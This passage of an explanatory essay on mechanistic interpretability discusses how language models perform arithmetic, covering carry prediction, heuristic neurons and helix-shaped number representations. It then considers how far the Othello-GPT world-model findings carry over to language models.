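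The carry rule comes from *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025). Language models usually write a sum from left to right, so they have to predict carries. The study finds that they use only the digits one place ahead to do this. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts no carry and gives 3 as the first digit. The correct answer is 402, because the units carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds.

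If the digits are random and there are $k$ numbers to add (up to ten), the carry from the units is at most $k-1$. The rule can only be wrong if the sum of the tens ends in one of the top $k-1$ digits, which has probability

$$\frac{k-1}{10}$$

This is 10% for two numbers of any length, but 40% for five. The rule is therefore as reliable per digit on longer numbers, but much less reliable when there are more numbers to add. Whether a rule is brittle depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones.

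*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a sceptical view that language models rely at best on complex heuristics and are not sensitive to underlying structure. The C0 rule is local but is part of that structure, so finding many local rules in a network does not show that it will fail on new inputs. The chess networks that lose to hostile opponents have readable boards, so a readable board does not show that a network will succeed on new inputs either.

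### Arithmetic in language models

The closest parallel to Othello-GPT's local rules comes from arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

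The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to types of pattern, though the matching was fairly loose because a 60% overlap counted as a match. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on prompts with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

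Nikankin and colleagues think local rules are enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, but not to do arithmetic, where no heuristic is likely to cover every result. But a combination of rules can be exact even if no single rule is. If one group of neurons indicates that the answer is between 155 and 164 and another that it ends in 8, the answer must be 158. Such rules may not work for larger numbers, whereas column addition does, and this is a more serious limit. The models they studied also read each number as a single token, and the researchers acknowledge that models which read digits separately might work differently.

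Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about three models, two of which were also in the earlier study. They found that the models represent a number $a$ roughly as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\right]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where $C$ is a matrix that they fit to the activations. Each period works like a clock hand. The hand with period 10 gives the last digit, and the hand with period 2 shows whether the number is even. To add $b$, a model can turn each hand further by the angle for $b$, which is one short procedure for every sum.

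To test whether GPT-J stores numbers as a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations. The real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34, the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21, and a standard compression of the same size raised it by only 6.13. This is good evidence for how GPT-J stores numbers, but weaker evidence for how it adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that all three models add by rotation, like turning the hands of a clock, mainly because the helix for $a+b$ appears at the end of the prompt. But any method that found the sum and stored it in the usual format would produce the same helix. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of the sums right, so any general procedure it uses is imprecise.

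The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that fires when the result ends in 8 could be responding to one position on the helix's period-10 circle, and a neuron that fires when the result falls in a range could be responding to the part of the helix that grows steadily. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such periodic features play a role, but argue they are only part of the mechanism.

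Later work has not settled the question. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate groups of neurons for the different digits of the answer, and concludes that models use structured processes and not just heuristics. But each group still has to account for carries from other digits, and an approximate rule could do that. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) lists evidence for both algorithms and heuristics.

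Transformers can learn a compact procedure under the right conditions. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that in a transformer trained on a task involving modular addition, the inputs to the neurons match the predicted periodic pattern almost perfectly. In Freeborn's modular addition experiment, the network learned the general rule under weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions. A useful next experiment would test whether a stronger penalty also makes the rules in an Othello network more regular.

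### How far Othello-GPT speaks to language models

The Othello-GPT work refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never lead a network to encode the state behind the tokens, since one counterexample is enough. It does not settle whether language models do the same, although the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *Does AI Understand the World*, calls it a compelling demonstration that they build world models. Millière and Buckner argue that for language models to do so, the text must contain enough information about the relevant part of the world, and learning it must reduce prediction error enough to be worthwhile. Othello-GPT's training meets the first condition perfectly, because the moves determine the board, and largely meets the second, but ordinary text may not meet either.

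Othello-GPT is also very large for its task. Mitchell suspects that humans form abstract models because their memory, speed and energy are limited. If limits have the same effect on networks, language models may have to share procedures more than Othello-GPT does, and its many local rules would be a poor guide to how language models work. But tighter limits could also leave a language model with cruder rules. Chawla and colleagues found that networks trained on two games shared one encoding of the board, but they tested only one size of network.

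Training data for games and text also differ. Moves in random games only have to be legal, while people write text for many reasons and cover some situations far more than others. Human games are more like text, and the results from them are mixed. Chess networks trained on human games encoded the board but still made illegal moves in unusual positions.

Researchers know the exact state of an Othello board, which is rarely possible for text. Millière and Buckner describe a 2021 experiment that avoided this problem with a small invented world, in which a language model read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. One text emptied the first beaker and another emptied the second. The researchers combined parts of the two encodings to represent a situation in which both were empty. The model's next instructions then fitted that situation more often than with either original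 encoding, but not always. In ordinary text, a failed search for such a state would be hard to interpret, because the model might not encode it or the researchers might have chosen the wrong labels, as Othello researchers first did with black and white.
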